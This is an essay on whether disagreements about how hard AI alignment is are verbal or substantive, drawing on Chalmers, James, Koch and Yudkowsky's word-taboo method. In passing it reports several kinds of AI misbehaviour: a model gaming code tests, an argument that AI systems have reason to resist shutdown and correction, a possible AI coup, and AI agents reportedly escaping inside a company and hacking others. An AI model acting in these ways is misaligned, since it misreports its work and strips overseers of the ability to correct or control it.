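# Verbal and substantive disagreement about how hard AI alignment is

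## The dispute over whether alignment is hard

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. It is needed because developers train modern systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. During training, software adjusts a vast quantity of numbers inside the system until its outputs score well on some measure, and a system can score well in ways that nobody wanted. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a habit of gaming the tests that check whether code works, when its developers wanted working code.

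Some writers use "alignment" more broadly. Singh, in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (2026), includes a match with human values as well as human intentions. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), distinguishes how to aim a powerful system at all from where to aim it, and he thinks the aiming is harder. Alignment in the basic sense covers only the aiming, so a system that fraudsters build to defraud people is aligned if it does so faithfully, though it is dangerous for other reasons.

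Most engineering failures are survivable because somebody can repair what failed. If a chatbot lies to its users, the company can retrain or withdraw it. This works only if people notice the fault and the system cannot stop them from fixing it. Both conditions become less likely to hold as systems grow more capable than their supervisors. Singh explains that people may no longer be able to evaluate such a system's reasoning or tell when its behaviour diverges from what they meant. Soares argues that almost any aim gives a system a reason to keep running, since it achieves nothing once switched off. He calls this a "convergent instrumental incentive". If a system has a misaligned aim, a reason to resist correction and the ability to resist it, there may be nobody left who can retrain it.

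Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher with much more moderate views than the most pessimistic writers, shares this worry. He grants in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps in something like an abrupt coup. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Eliezer of the title, uses the term "first critical try" for the first time an AI system could cause an irreversible catastrophe if it were misaligned. Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on that try, but thinks they can learn something useful from earlier experiments and failures.

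The dispute over whether alignment is "hard" is among people who accept that the danger from AI is real. Many others reject that premise. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* (2026), Olson quotes Amjad Masad, chief executive of the software company Replit, who expects bottlenecks on intelligence that will take years to solve. Olson also recalls that the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared fears about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

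### The parties

Pessimists think that catastrophe from misaligned AI is very likely on the present course. The best known are Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives its research scientists' view that if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, "the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe". Yudkowsky thinks humanity must succeed on the first critical try and will not have had enough time to practise. Soares thinks science has mastered this kind of technical problem before, but that almost nobody is working on its central parts.

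Yudkowsky and Soares made their case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and have not softened their position since. For the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) gave away a thousand electronic copies and recounted the year's events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. Those events included AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May and began hacking other companies in July.

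Moderates think that such a catastrophe is a serious risk, but that people will more likely than not avoid it. Christiano thinks that nobody yet knows how hard the problem is, and that there is "a lot of survival probability" in the worlds where it turns out easier than feared. Leike thinks researchers can avoid having to align a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) themselves if they have an AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He thinks such an AI system is in sight.

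Evan Hubinger, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, stands somewhere between. In September 2026 a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and Hubinger publicly said Coxon was right. Olson reports that Hubinger put the chance of that at more than 10 percent within a decade. In the rest of his statement, quoted by Singh, he said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to do so. His estimate is consistent with a moderate view, and his description of the work with a pessimistic one.

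Moderates have grown more confident, partly because the way AI systems are trained has changed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), a survey of researchers' opinions, describes a 2019 debate among leading computer scientists over whether an AI system could ever understand human values. The dominant systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it was unclear how anyone would teach such a system about kindness or honesty. Developers then turned to language models, which learn first from vast amounts of human writing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher at the research groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, says that this training yields a system that understands human values "fairly innately". Each new model has also been a fairly small step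 from the last, so researchers have been able to find faults in one and correct them in the next. These developments remove one reason people had for thinking alignment hopeless, though they don't show that a system will act on the values it understands.

Someone could consistently accept all three of the following estimates of AI risk, because they cover different outcomes and rest on different assumptions. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8 percent, down from 40–50 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks the world could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent, given the political will to coordinate between countries and spend heavily on safety, a great effort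 that nobody has yet made. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, a figure that covers any very bad outcome, including those short of extinction.

### Hard, solvable, or both

The same trouble arises with words. Hubinger titled a November 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*. Leike, at the same company and with access to the same models, wrote beneath the title of *Alignment is not solved* that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". A reader who saw only "hard" and "solvable" would assume that at least one of the two men was wrong.

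Yet a problem can be both hard and solvable, just as climbing Everest is hard but people do it. Classifying writers by how difficult they say alignment is can also put them in the wrong camp, as it would with both Soares and Leike. Soares, a pessimist, complains that many people think he finds alignment "extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level", and he calls this "flatly false". Leike, who says he has never been more optimistic, writes that aligning superintelligence "might end up being extremely difficult".

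Hubinger and Leike could both be right if they are talking about different things. One might be thinking of the models that companies sell today and the other of machines that outthink their makers. "Hard" might describe the amount of work, and "solvable" whether the work can succeed at all. Or one might be describing the problem and the other the chances that the people who have to solve it will succeed, which can be quite different. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, told an interviewer in December 2025 that safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies will not produce it without regulation, according to Transformer. Christiano says of alignment that "even if it's easy we may well fail to solve it".

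Each of these reconciliations is a guess about what someone meant and has to be checked against what they wrote. None of them settles the whole dispute, because two people can agree that a problem is both hard and solvable and still expect entirely different futures.

### The squirrel and the murder

Philosophers have a stock example of a dispute that dissolves once someone clarifies what the words mean. In *What Pragmatism Means*, a lecture published in 1907, the American philosopher and psychologist William James describes returning from a walk on a camping trip to find the whole party in "a ferocious metaphysical dispute" about an imaginary squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk, with a man on the other side. The man runs round the tree to see it, but the squirrel moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. The man certainly goes round the tree, but the campers were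 evenly split on whether he goes round the squirrel, and each side wanted James's vote.

He told them that it depended on what they meant by "going round". If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south, west and north again, the man does go round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it, on its left and in front again, he does not, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. The campers already agreed about every movement of man and animal, so they had no further facts about either to find out.

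One or two of the disputants called this "a shuffling evasion" and said that they meant plain English "round". Their complaint has some merit, since English might favour one of the two senses. But checking a dictionary would only have taught them about English usage, and they would have learned nothing new about the squirrel.

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, uses the campers' dispute over whether the man went round the squirrel as his model. A dispute is verbal, on his account, when the disagreement about the world disappears, or ought to, once the parties settle the question of language. He cautions that no sentence is a verbal matter by itself. If the campers had agreed that the man went round some animal but disagreed about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, they could have argued over the same sentence, and the argument would have been about zoology. Likewise, whether a dispute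 over "alignment is hard" is verbal depends on who is arguing and what they already agree about.

For contrast, Chalmers mentions people who disagree over whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer. A jury acquitted Simpson, a former American football star, in 1995 of killing his ex-wife and her friend, but many people went on believing that he did it. A believer and a doubter who accepted the same definition of murder would still disagree, because they differ over what happened on a particular night, and only evidence about that night could resolve their disagreement. Such a disagreement is substantive, meaning that it is about the subject itself and remains when both sides agree on what their words mean. The believer and the doubter also apply the word "murderer" to different people while meaning the same thing by it. Similarly, when one researcher calls alignment hard and another declines to,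 they may mean the same thing by "hard" and disagree about alignment.

Many real disputes are partly verbal and partly substantive. Chalmers thinks that many philosophical disagreements are at least partly verbal, and that clarifying the terms reduces the disagreement without eliminating it.

James's rough test for whether anything remains of a dispute was to ask what practical difference it would make if one side rather than the other were right. If it would make none, he considered the dispute idle. He borrowed an illustration from the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who compared a long controversy over the structure of certain compounds to a quarrel about whether a brownie or an elf makes dough rise. People who disagree about alignment do behave differently. Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, while Yudkowsky and colleagues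 are calling for "all hands on deck". This is a reason to suspect that they disagree about more than vocabulary, but it isn't proof, because people who misunderstand each other can also act differently.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Chalmers calls merely verbal disputes "impediments to understanding", and the first problem they cause is wasted work. A critic who argues that alignment is technically manageable, thinking that this answers Soares, has refuted something Soares does not believe. Soares is pessimistic because hardly anyone is attempting the central parts of the problem, and the critic's argument does not address that.

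Arguments over a word also hide agreement. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how hard alignment is, but Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky lists nineteen points of agreement before its first disagreement. These points include the claims that no current plan for aligning AI is especially likely to work without a great deal of revision, and that stopping everyone from building powerful AI would be politically difficult.

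Mistaking a substantive disagreement for a verbal one may be worse than the reverse, because it looks wise and gives both sides a reason to stop looking for evidence. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether Stockfish, a very strong chess program, "wants" to win, and reply, "That's between you and your dictionary." The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that whether an AI system wants anything matters for predicting what it will do. The dismissal seems fair enough for a chess program, at least between people who expect the same moves from it, but the question could still matter for later systems. If real wants would make some future machine behave differently, then people who disagree about whether it will have them also disagree about what it will do.

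A peacemaker could do the same damage with "hard" and "solvable" by noting that Hubinger's phrase and Leike's can both be true, and concluding that the two men agree. If they in fact expected different results from handing alignment research over to AI systems, the peacemaker would have persuaded them to drop the one question that an experiment might have decided. A company choosing how fast to proceed would then plan as if its experts agreed.

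## What makes a dispute merely verbal

James settled the campers' argument by asking what they meant. Philosophers have since proposed several definitions of a verbal dispute. These definitions classify simple misunderstandings the same way but differ on cases where people are mistaken about what their own words mean or about which topic they are discussing.

### The whale and the deferential squirrel

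Suppose Priya says that alignment is hard and Tom says that it isn't. Priya uses "hard" to mean "in need of thousands of person-years of skilled work", and Tom uses it to mean "unlikely to succeed". If both think the work is enormous but will probably succeed, they have nothing to argue about.

A common definition, which Chalmers examines first, fits this case. A dispute over a sentence is verbal if each party would define it using a different replacement sentence, and both agree on whether each replacement is true. The replacements must be equivalent to the original by definition. If they only had to match it in truth value, some substantive disputes would count as verbal. Suppose one person thinks that "O. J. Simpson is a murderer" and "grass is green" are both true, while another thinks that "O. J. Simpson is a murderer" and "grass is purple" are both false. They agree on the color of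 grass, so the looser definition would count their dispute about Simpson as verbal.

Chalmers thinks a dispute that meets the strict version is verbal if the parties genuinely agree about the replacements. But this version misses many verbal disputes, because many words have no clear definition. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, says the whale is a fish. He also accepts, from the naturalist Linnaeus, that whales have lungs and warm blood and that other fish don't. He and Linnaeus need not disagree about whales. Ishmael sorts animals by how they look and live, while Linnaeus sorts them by their biology, and neither needs a definition of "fish" to do it. "Hard" is no easier to define than "fish", so a test that required definitions would miss many verbal disputes about alignment.

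An alternative is to set definitions aside and compare the propositions, or claims, that the disputed sentence expresses for each party. On this view, a dispute is verbal if the sentence expresses one proposition for the party who accepts it and a different one for the party who rejects it, and both agree that the first proposition is true and the second is false. The dispute between Ishmael and Linnaeus then counts as verbal, whether or not they can define their terms.

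Chalmers rejects this definition too, using a modified version of James's story. Suppose both campers intend "go round" to mean whatever English speakers mean by it, and English speakers mean only one thing. Then the campers are talking about the same proposition, and one of them is wrong. (The campers who told James that they meant plain English "round" were close to this position.) But that camper is wrong only about English. They still agree about every step the man took, so the argument is as pointless as before.

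Chalmers calls a dispute "narrowly verbal" if the parties express different propositions, and "broadly verbal" if it is pointless in the same way, whether or not they do. He is mainly interested in the broad kind. He doesn't argue with people who would reserve the term "verbal dispute" for the narrow kind, because that argument would itself be verbal.

### Imagined communities

Eli Hirsch, a philosopher who thinks that many disputes in metaphysics are verbal, deals with deference by imagining each speaker in a community where everybody uses words as that speaker does. The dispute is verbal if the two speakers, interpreting each other's languages correctly, would agree that each speaks the truth in their own language. A camper who defers to people who talk just as he does keeps his own usage, so the two campers would be speaking different languages and both would be right.

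According to Chalmers, Hirsch's test fails when a mistake about a word has nothing to do with deference. Suppose two people agree that Sue said something false while believing it to be true, and agree on how far she is to blame. One of them says that Sue lied, because he carelessly assumed that any false statement is a lie. With a little reflection he would withdraw the charge, because his own concept of lying already excludes honest mistakes. In a community of people exactly like him, everyone would share that concept and apply it carelessly, so his claim about Sue would still be false. The test therefore seems to count the dispute as substantive, though the two people agree about everything Sue did.

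Kocurek's *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans* discusses Hirsch's simpler version of the idea, on which a dispute is merely verbal if each side can "plausibly interpret" the other as speaking a language in which its assertions are true. The word "plausibly" is essential because, as Hirsch acknowledges, a strange enough interpretation can make almost anyone right. He judges plausibility mainly by charity, which means preferring interpretations on which people say reasonable and accurate things, though he allows that other considerations may count.

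Interpreting experts charitably when they argue is risky. A charitable interpreter favours any reading of "hard" and "solvable" that makes both Hubinger and Leike right, whether or not either of them meant it. Koch (2025), in *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context*, points out that any charitable interpreter who is not omniscient will sometimes misread people.

### Disagreeing wholly because of a word

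Chalmers's definition covers all these cases. A dispute over a sentence is broadly verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it, and the dispute arises "wholly in virtue of" that disagreement. The campers argue only because they disagree about what "go round" means, and Sue's critics only because they disagree about what "lie" means.

"In virtue of" has to mean more than "because of". Suppose two researchers argue over the definition of "alignment", come to dislike each other, and then contradict each other about every experiment. Their argument over the word caused the later disputes, which are still about experiments. Chalmers wants the disagreement about meaning to explain the dispute more directly. As a rough check, he suggests asking whether the parties, if reasonable, would agree on the sentence once they agreed on the meaning of the word. He admits that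 this check has exceptions. For instance, agreeing on the word might make two people so cooperative that they gave way on the facts as well.

One might object that Chalmers has the explanation backwards. Perhaps the campers first disagree about whether this path counts as going round, and only then form different beliefs about what the phrase means, if they form any. Chalmers does not claim to know whether this is right, so he offers his formula to point to a familiar phenomenon rather than as a strict definition. Kocurek avoids the question of which comes first by saying that a verbal disagreement consists in two people interpreting a word differently, just as being a bachelor consists in being an unmarried man. The disagreement and the difference in interpretation then need not cause each other.

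In practice Chalmers also asks, much as James did, what depends on the answer. This question can only be a guide, because some pointless disputes are about facts. Two people could argue over whether the number of odd digits in the first 10<sup>100</sup> digits of pi is odd or even. One of them is right about pi, even though nothing else depends on the answer.

### What the speakers meant

By Carrie Jenkins's definition, quoted in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground* (Miller, 2022), two people have a merely verbal dispute if they sincerely engage in what looks like a dispute but do not disagree about its subject matter, and only appear to disagree because they use some relevant language differently. Her definition does not mention beliefs about meaning.

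Miller thinks this is nearly right but that "subject matter" is too vague. In Miller's example, Aidan says that Bernie Sanders won the election with 79.6 percent of the vote, and Evan replies that it was 69.8 percent. Aidan is talking about the Democratic primary in Alaska and Evan about the one in Hawaii, and both figures are correct. They agree on what "election" means but not on which election is under discussion. We can say that their subject matters differ, but only because we already know how the misunderstanding arose. Kocurek has the opposite worry, that if any topic counts as a subject matter, then people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet share the subject of Pluto's planethood, and no dispute would ever be verbal.

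People arguing about alignment can easily talk past each other. One person says that alignment is going well, thinking of this year's chatbots, while another says that it is going badly, thinking of superintelligence. Both may mean the same thing by "alignment", so defining the term would not help them see that they are talking about different systems.

As a remedy, Miller borrows the idea of common ground from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. A claim is common ground if everyone in a conversation accepts it, believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. Miller counts a dispute as merely verbal if both parties' claims are already common ground and they fail to notice because of how they are using language. This definition makes "subject matter" more exact, but it seems too strict, because two strangers can talk past each other without having any idea what the other accepts.

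Brendan Balcerak Jackson (2014), in *Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness*, treats a merely verbal dispute as a defect in a conversation, in which the parties differ over which question they are answering. Priya is answering how much work alignment needs, and Tom is answering whether it will succeed. Koch suggests testing whether two people are answering different questions by asking whether someone could accept one person's answer and consistently accept either the other's answer or its opposite. Here someone could, because alignment could take an enormous amount of work and either succeed or fail.

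Jackson's main conclusion is that a question isn't empty just because two people are answering different ones. This matters for alignment because how much work it needs and whether it will succeed are both questions about the world. If Priya and Tom discover that they agree on both, their dispute is over, but they may both be wrong, and someone else may have good reason to disagree with them.

Inga Vermeulen explains what goes wrong in a verbal dispute in terms of speaker's meaning, which is what a person intends to convey by an expression, even if the dictionary defines it differently. On her definition, a dispute is verbal if one party asserts a sentence and the other denies it, what they mean does not conflict, and each takes the other to be denying what they themselves mean. Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, shows why intentions matter with an example.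 Anna, a German speaker who has muddled her English number words, says that one billion is 1,000,000. Ben says that it is not. By "billion" Anna means a million, and she and Ben agree on all the arithmetic. They are talking past each other, even though "billion" is not vague and Anna has misused it.

What a speaker intends can be ambiguous. Kocurek gives the example of Greta, who is learning English and thinks "grass" means snow. When she says "Grass is white", she is trying to say that snow is white. But she also intends to use "grass" as English speakers do, and in that sense she has said something false about grass. Kocurek uses the first sense, which is what the speaker takes herself to be saying. This gives the right result for the campers who defer to English, because each has a different path in mind.

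Miller objects that Vermeulen's definition cannot cover the pub argument, since Aidan and Evan use different sentences with different percentages. This seems a small problem, because Evan's "no" denies Aidan's sentence, and a slight extension of the definition would cover that. A more serious difficulty, a practical one, is that intentions are harder to look up than definitions. To find out what a researcher meant by "hard", one has to look at the surrounding argument, especially the researcher's evidence and conclusions.

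Most of these philosophers agree about ordinary cases. Knoll finds wide acceptance of two conditions: the parties do not disagree about the subject they are discussing, and they use at least one key expression differently. Calling the dispute "merely" verbal adds that nothing of interest depends on the word. When a court decides whether a killing counts as murder, the question is partly about a word, but the court can't drop it because the defendant's punishment depends on the answer. People who know that they use a word differently and argue over how everyone ought to use it are not having a merely verbal dispute either. Philosophers call this kind of argument a metalinguistic negotiation.

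### One sentence, different pairs

Chalmers uses free will to show that a dispute over the same question can be substantive between some people and verbal between others. P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson disagreed about whether free will could exist if earlier causes determine everything, and Chalmers suggests that their disagreement may have been about moral responsibility. J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom also took opposite sides on this question, but may have agreed about responsibility and differed only over what to call "free will".

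The same could happen with alignment. When Priya says "Alignment is hard" and Tom answers "No, it isn't", their dispute is merely verbal. Lena gives Priya the same answer, but she thinks a small team could finish the work in a few months, and Priya disagrees with her about how much work there is. Showing that Hubinger and Leike mean different things by their words would therefore not show whether the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano is merely verbal.

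Chalmers calls a dispute partly verbal if it arises partly from a disagreement about a word and partly from a substantive disagreement. Typically the parties take the disputed sentence to mean different things, and they also disagree about whether at least one of those things is true.

Priya's argument with Tom would be partly verbal if she thought the work would probably fail. Tom says, "Alignment isn't hard, we're on course to solve it." Priya still uses "hard" to mean the amount of work, and Tom still agrees with her about that. Once they notice that they are using the word differently, they can stop arguing about the amount of work, but they still disagree about whether it will succeed. Knowing that a dispute is partly verbal doesn't tell us how much disagreement will remain. Clearing up the word might remove nine-tenths of what two people say to each other and still leave the one disagreement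 that should decide what a company does.

### Agreement that is merely verbal

People who believe different things can also seem to agree because they use the same words. Chalmers mentions this only briefly, and Koch thinks philosophers have neglected it. He imagines two prime ministers discussing recent events in a third country. One says the events call for "a strong signal", and the other agrees. The first approves of the events and is thinking of economic benefits, while the second disapproves and is thinking of sanctions.

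Koch defines a merely verbal agreement as one in which the listener mistakes what the speaker is asserting, and believes what they think they heard but not what the speaker meant. In his strong version, the listener thinks the speaker's real claim is false. Only one person has to misunderstand, and the listener doesn't need to say anything. If the listener openly accepts the sentence and both misread each other, Koch calls the exchange a merely verbal accord. Each then leaves believing that the other has accepted something the other never considered.

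False agreement lasts longer than false disagreement, because agreement is a reason to stop talking and start acting. In Koch's example, two researchers, Susan and Fred, agree to meet "biweekly", but Susan means every other week and Fred means twice a week. Fred books the rooms, and neither discovers the mistake until Susan fails to turn up. If they had wrongly thought they disagreed, they would have kept discussing the schedule and probably found the mistake. Koch doesn't claim that false agreement does more harm overall, which would depend on how often each mistake happens and what is at stake.

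Suppose a safety researcher tells the head of an AI company that alignment is hard, and the head agrees. Both leave the meeting satisfied, but they mean different things by "hard". The researcher means that nobody will manage it before AI becomes smarter than the people who build it, and expects the company to slow down. The head means that it will take a lot of engineers, and starts hiring them.

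Surveys can contain the same kind of agreement. Koch cites one in which 70.9 percent of 1,041 philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that conceptual analysis is the most useful or important philosophical method. Yet some philosophers say that conceptual analysis uses intuitions about cases to examine our concepts, while others say that it uses argument to examine things themselves, such as knowledge and freedom. If a poll found that most AI researchers call alignment hard, there would be the same doubt about what they had agreed to. Koch adds that people with different theories of a thing may still use the word for it in the same way. If two philosophers with rival theories of conceptual analysis both use the phrase for whatever method a certain book employs, their agreement is real.

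Koch suspects a merely verbal agreement when two people accept the same thesis but dispute most of the arguments and claims around it. Christiano's nineteen points of agreement with Yudkowsky are therefore as worth checking for differences in meaning as his disagreements are. For example, both say that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but the shared wording doesn't establish that they mean the same thing.

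## Testing a dispute by removing the disputed word

James could end the campers' argument because he saw two things that they might mean by "going round". Identifying such meanings is often difficult, because many people cannot say exactly what they mean by a word, and someone reading two researchers' essays cannot ask them. Chalmers proposes a test called the method of elimination, in which the parties stop using the disputed word and try to state their disagreement without it. The test does not require anyone to define the word.

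### The method of elimination

The test has four steps:

1. Bar the disputed word. The parties may neither use it nor talk about it, and to save time they also give up any word that both accept as a synonym.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that one party accepts and the other rejects. Their disagreement over it must be substantive, and settling it must at least partly settle the original dispute.
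3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal. If nobody can find one, it probably was.
4. If the new sentence contains another suspect word, bar that word too and repeat the test.

In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers applies the test to people who disagree over whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy. Without the word "alone", they can still disagree over whether anyone helped Oswald with his plan, so their dispute is at least partly substantive. People who disagree over whether Pluto is a planet have more trouble stating a disagreement without the word "planet". They might still disagree over whether scientists should respect tradition, which could affect whether they call Pluto a planet. But Chalmers doesn't count that disagreement as part of the original one, because it bears on Pluto only through the question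 of how to use the word.

The new sentence doesn't have to mean the same as the old one. "Others helped Oswald with his plan" captures something the parties were arguing about, even though it doesn't define "Oswald did not act alone". The test can therefore be used on words such as "fish" and "hard" that nobody can define neatly.

Removing the disputed word also avoids an objection to Chalmers's definition of a verbal dispute. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, argues that the definition assumes speakers have beliefs about what their words mean, whereas children seem to learn to talk before they can make judgements about words. People don't need such beliefs to find that they no longer disagree once the word is removed.

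Finding a suitable sentence is strong evidence that a dispute has some substance, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that it has none, because the parties may not have looked for long enough. Knoll points out that philosophers usually choose their words carefully, so anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof. The same caution seems right when judging disputes between researchers who have argued about alignment for years.

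### Replacing one word with two

Many disputes consist of rival answers to a question such as "What is free will?" For these, Chalmers suggests a variant that he calls the subscript gambit. The parties stop using the disputed word, X, and introduce two new words, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, one for each side's answer.

Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They can call the first ability "freedom<sub>1</sub>" and the second "freedom<sub>2</sub>". They may find that they disagree over whether people need freedom<sub>2</sub> to be morally responsible for their actions. If so, they can argue about that instead, though they may have to test "morally responsible" in the same way. Or they may agree that freedom<sub>1</sub> brings a watered-down kind of responsibility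 and is somewhat valuable, and that freedom<sub>2</sub> would be very valuable. In that case they probably disagreed only about the word "freedom".

This variant relies on what people say they mean, and they can be wrong about that. In an example from Cohnitz, one person believes he uses "bachelor" for any man, and another believes he uses it for any unmarried person. If they considered some cases, they would find they both use it only for unmarried men. Giving them separate terms, "bachelor<sub>1</sub>" and "bachelor<sub>2</sub>", would create a difference in meaning where there was none. To find out what a researcher means by "hard", it is therefore safer to describe some problems and ask which are hard than to ask for a definition.

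### Taboo your words

Yudkowsky, one of the leading pessimists, recommends nearly the same test in *Taboo Your Words* (2008). He named it after a party game in which players get a partner to guess a word without saying it or any of five related words. He seems to have arrived at the idea independently. He wrote in 2008 that he had practised blanking words out of his mind for years. Chalmers used the method in a 2005 conference talk but didn't publish his article until 2011, and the article doesn't cite Yudkowsky.

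In *Taboo Your Words*, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. When neither may use the word "sound", Albert says that the tree causes vibrations in the air, and Barry says that it causes no experience of hearing. Neither denies what the other has said, so the dispute is over.

Banning a word can also reveal a disagreement. Yudkowsky guesses that if someone asked a group of futurists whether artificial intelligence would arrive within thirty years, at least half would say yes and be pleased that they agreed. If they then had to describe what they expected to see without using "artificial intelligence", "computers" or "think", they might find that they expected very different things.

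Yudkowsky's rules are stricter than Chalmers's. In a dispute about free will, Yudkowsky would also ban "choose", "decide" and "responsible", whereas Chalmers lets people argue about responsibility and bars that word only if it causes trouble. Yudkowsky also warns against replacing the old word with a new one, as the subscript gambit does. That warning is useful here because someone who says that alignment is "hard<sub>1</sub>" still hasn't said how much work it needs. He wants people to describe what they could observe and the mechanisms behind it.

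The *Rationalist Taboo* entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where Yudkowsky published his post, extends the ban on a disputed word to all its synonyms. People arguing about alignment would then have to avoid "hard", "difficult", "tough" and "challenging", and presumably "easy" too.

### An example in researcher-years

Priya and Tom, the imaginary pair who argued over whether alignment is hard, can try the test with invented figures. A researcher-year is the work one researcher does in a year.

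Suppose Tom and Priya both think that alignment needs 1,000 researcher-years of work and that researchers will complete only 100 before the first critical try. Both also think that the chance of success is 10 percent with 100 researcher-years and 90 percent with 1,000. Tom says that alignment is hard. Priya says that it isn't, because a thousand people could do the work in a year.

When Priya and Tom can't use "hard" or its synonyms, they give the same answers about how much work alignment needs, how much of that work people will do in time and how likely alignment is to succeed. Both would also raise their estimate of the chance of success to 90 percent if they learned that researchers would have time to do all the work. They agree about everything that bears on their dispute, so it is merely verbal.

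Replacing "hard" with two terms shows how the dispute arose. A task is hard (work) if it needs a great deal of skilled work, however much time is available. It is hard (odds) if people are unlikely to achieve it under the conditions they expect. As in their first argument, Priya means hard (work), with a threshold of several thousand person-years, and Tom means hard (odds). Each can accept the other's claim. Tom might object that 1,000 researcher-years is already "a great deal" of work, but if they stopped using that phrase too, they would still agree on the 1,000.

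Next, suppose that Priya thinks alignment needs only 150 researcher-years, while Tom still thinks it needs 1,000. Both still expect researchers to complete 100 in time. To work out Priya's odds, suppose that both also think the chance of success rises in a straight line with the share of the necessary work that researchers complete, from 10 percent when they have done a tenth of it to 90 percent when they have done it all. Priya expects them to do two-thirds of the work, so she puts the chance of success at about 60 percent:

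10 + 80 × (2/3 − 1/10) ÷ (9/10) ≈ 60

Tom still puts it at 10 percent. They say the same things about "hard" as before, but they can now state their disagreement without using the word. Tom accepts that alignment needs more than 500 researcher-years and that it will probably fail, and Priya rejects both claims. They could also look for evidence, since after the first 50 researcher-years Priya would expect researchers to have done a third of the work and Tom would expect a twentieth.

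This dispute is partly verbal. If the evidence persuaded Tom that alignment needed only 150 researcher-years, he would expect it to succeed and would stop calling it hard, so he and Priya would agree. But if the evidence persuaded Priya that alignment needed 1,000, she would agree with Tom about the work and the odds and still say that alignment isn't hard, so they would disagree only about the word "hard".

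Finally, suppose both say that alignment is hard. Priya now thinks it needs 5,000 researcher-years, but that researchers will complete them all in time and have a 90 percent chance of success. Tom keeps his original figures and his 10 percent. Their agreement is only verbal. Without the word "hard", they would disagree about how much work alignment needs, how much of it people will do and whether it will probably succeed.

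Even if Priya and Tom both used "hard" to mean that success is unlikely, the shared word could hide a large disagreement. If Priya put the chance of success at 40 percent and Tom put it at 2 percent, both would believe that alignment will probably fail, but they might want very different things done about it.

### Where the test can mislead

Chalmers presents the method as a heuristic for judging unclear cases by comparing them with clear ones. He doesn't present it as a mechanical procedure or a definition of a verbal dispute. It couldn't serve as a definition, since people have to recognise a substantive disagreement to use it.

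One limitation is that people using the test can find a substantive dispute that was not part of the original one. When Priya and Tom first argued, before they had any figures, they disagreed only about the word, and both expected alignment to succeed. But suppose they also disagree about who will do the research. Priya thinks people will have to do nearly all of it. Tom thinks AI systems will do a large part, but that people will still have to do thousands of person-years of work.

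If Tom came to agree with Priya about who will do the research, he might expect alignment to fail and start calling it hard. If Priya came to agree with Tom, she might decide that people had little left to do and stop calling it hard. Either way, they would then agree on whether to call alignment hard, so their disagreement about who will do the research looks like part of their dispute over whether it is hard, even though that dispute arose only because they used the word differently.

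Chalmers thinks such cases are uncommon, because the parties must disagree both about the new question and about what follows from it. He also thinks they do little harm, since the parties end up discussing something substantive. Such cases matter more to someone trying to understand an old argument. If Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagree about something after giving up the word "hard", that may not be what they were arguing about when they used the word.

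The test can also fail because people run out of words, which Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. He imagines a language whose only descriptive word is "tall". If its speakers gave up that word, they could still disagree about people's heights, but they couldn't state the disagreement.

People in a moral dispute can run out of other words for what they disagree about. Suppose a Kantian, who judges acts by whether they respect certain duties, and a consequentialist, who judges them by their results, disagree over whether an act is right. Without the word "right", they can argue about whether people ought to do it. If they also give up "ought" and every other moral word, they may find that they agree about all the remaining facts, such as who benefits and who suffers. Yet they still seem to disagree about whether the act is right. Chalmers thinks they may have reached a bedrock concept, one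 so basic that nobody can clarify disputes about it in more basic terms, so he doesn't conclude that their dispute is verbal.

Consciousness may be another bedrock concept. People who disagree over whether mice are conscious can ask instead whether mice have experiences, but this hardly clarifies anything. Chalmers admits that he has no foolproof way to identify bedrock concepts, and other philosophers disagree with him about particular cases. Daniel Dennett argues that once we know everything a mind does, such as what it can discriminate and report, any further question about whether it is conscious is empty. Yudkowsky's demand for observations and mechanisms, taken literally, would also seem to leave little room for bedrock disputes.

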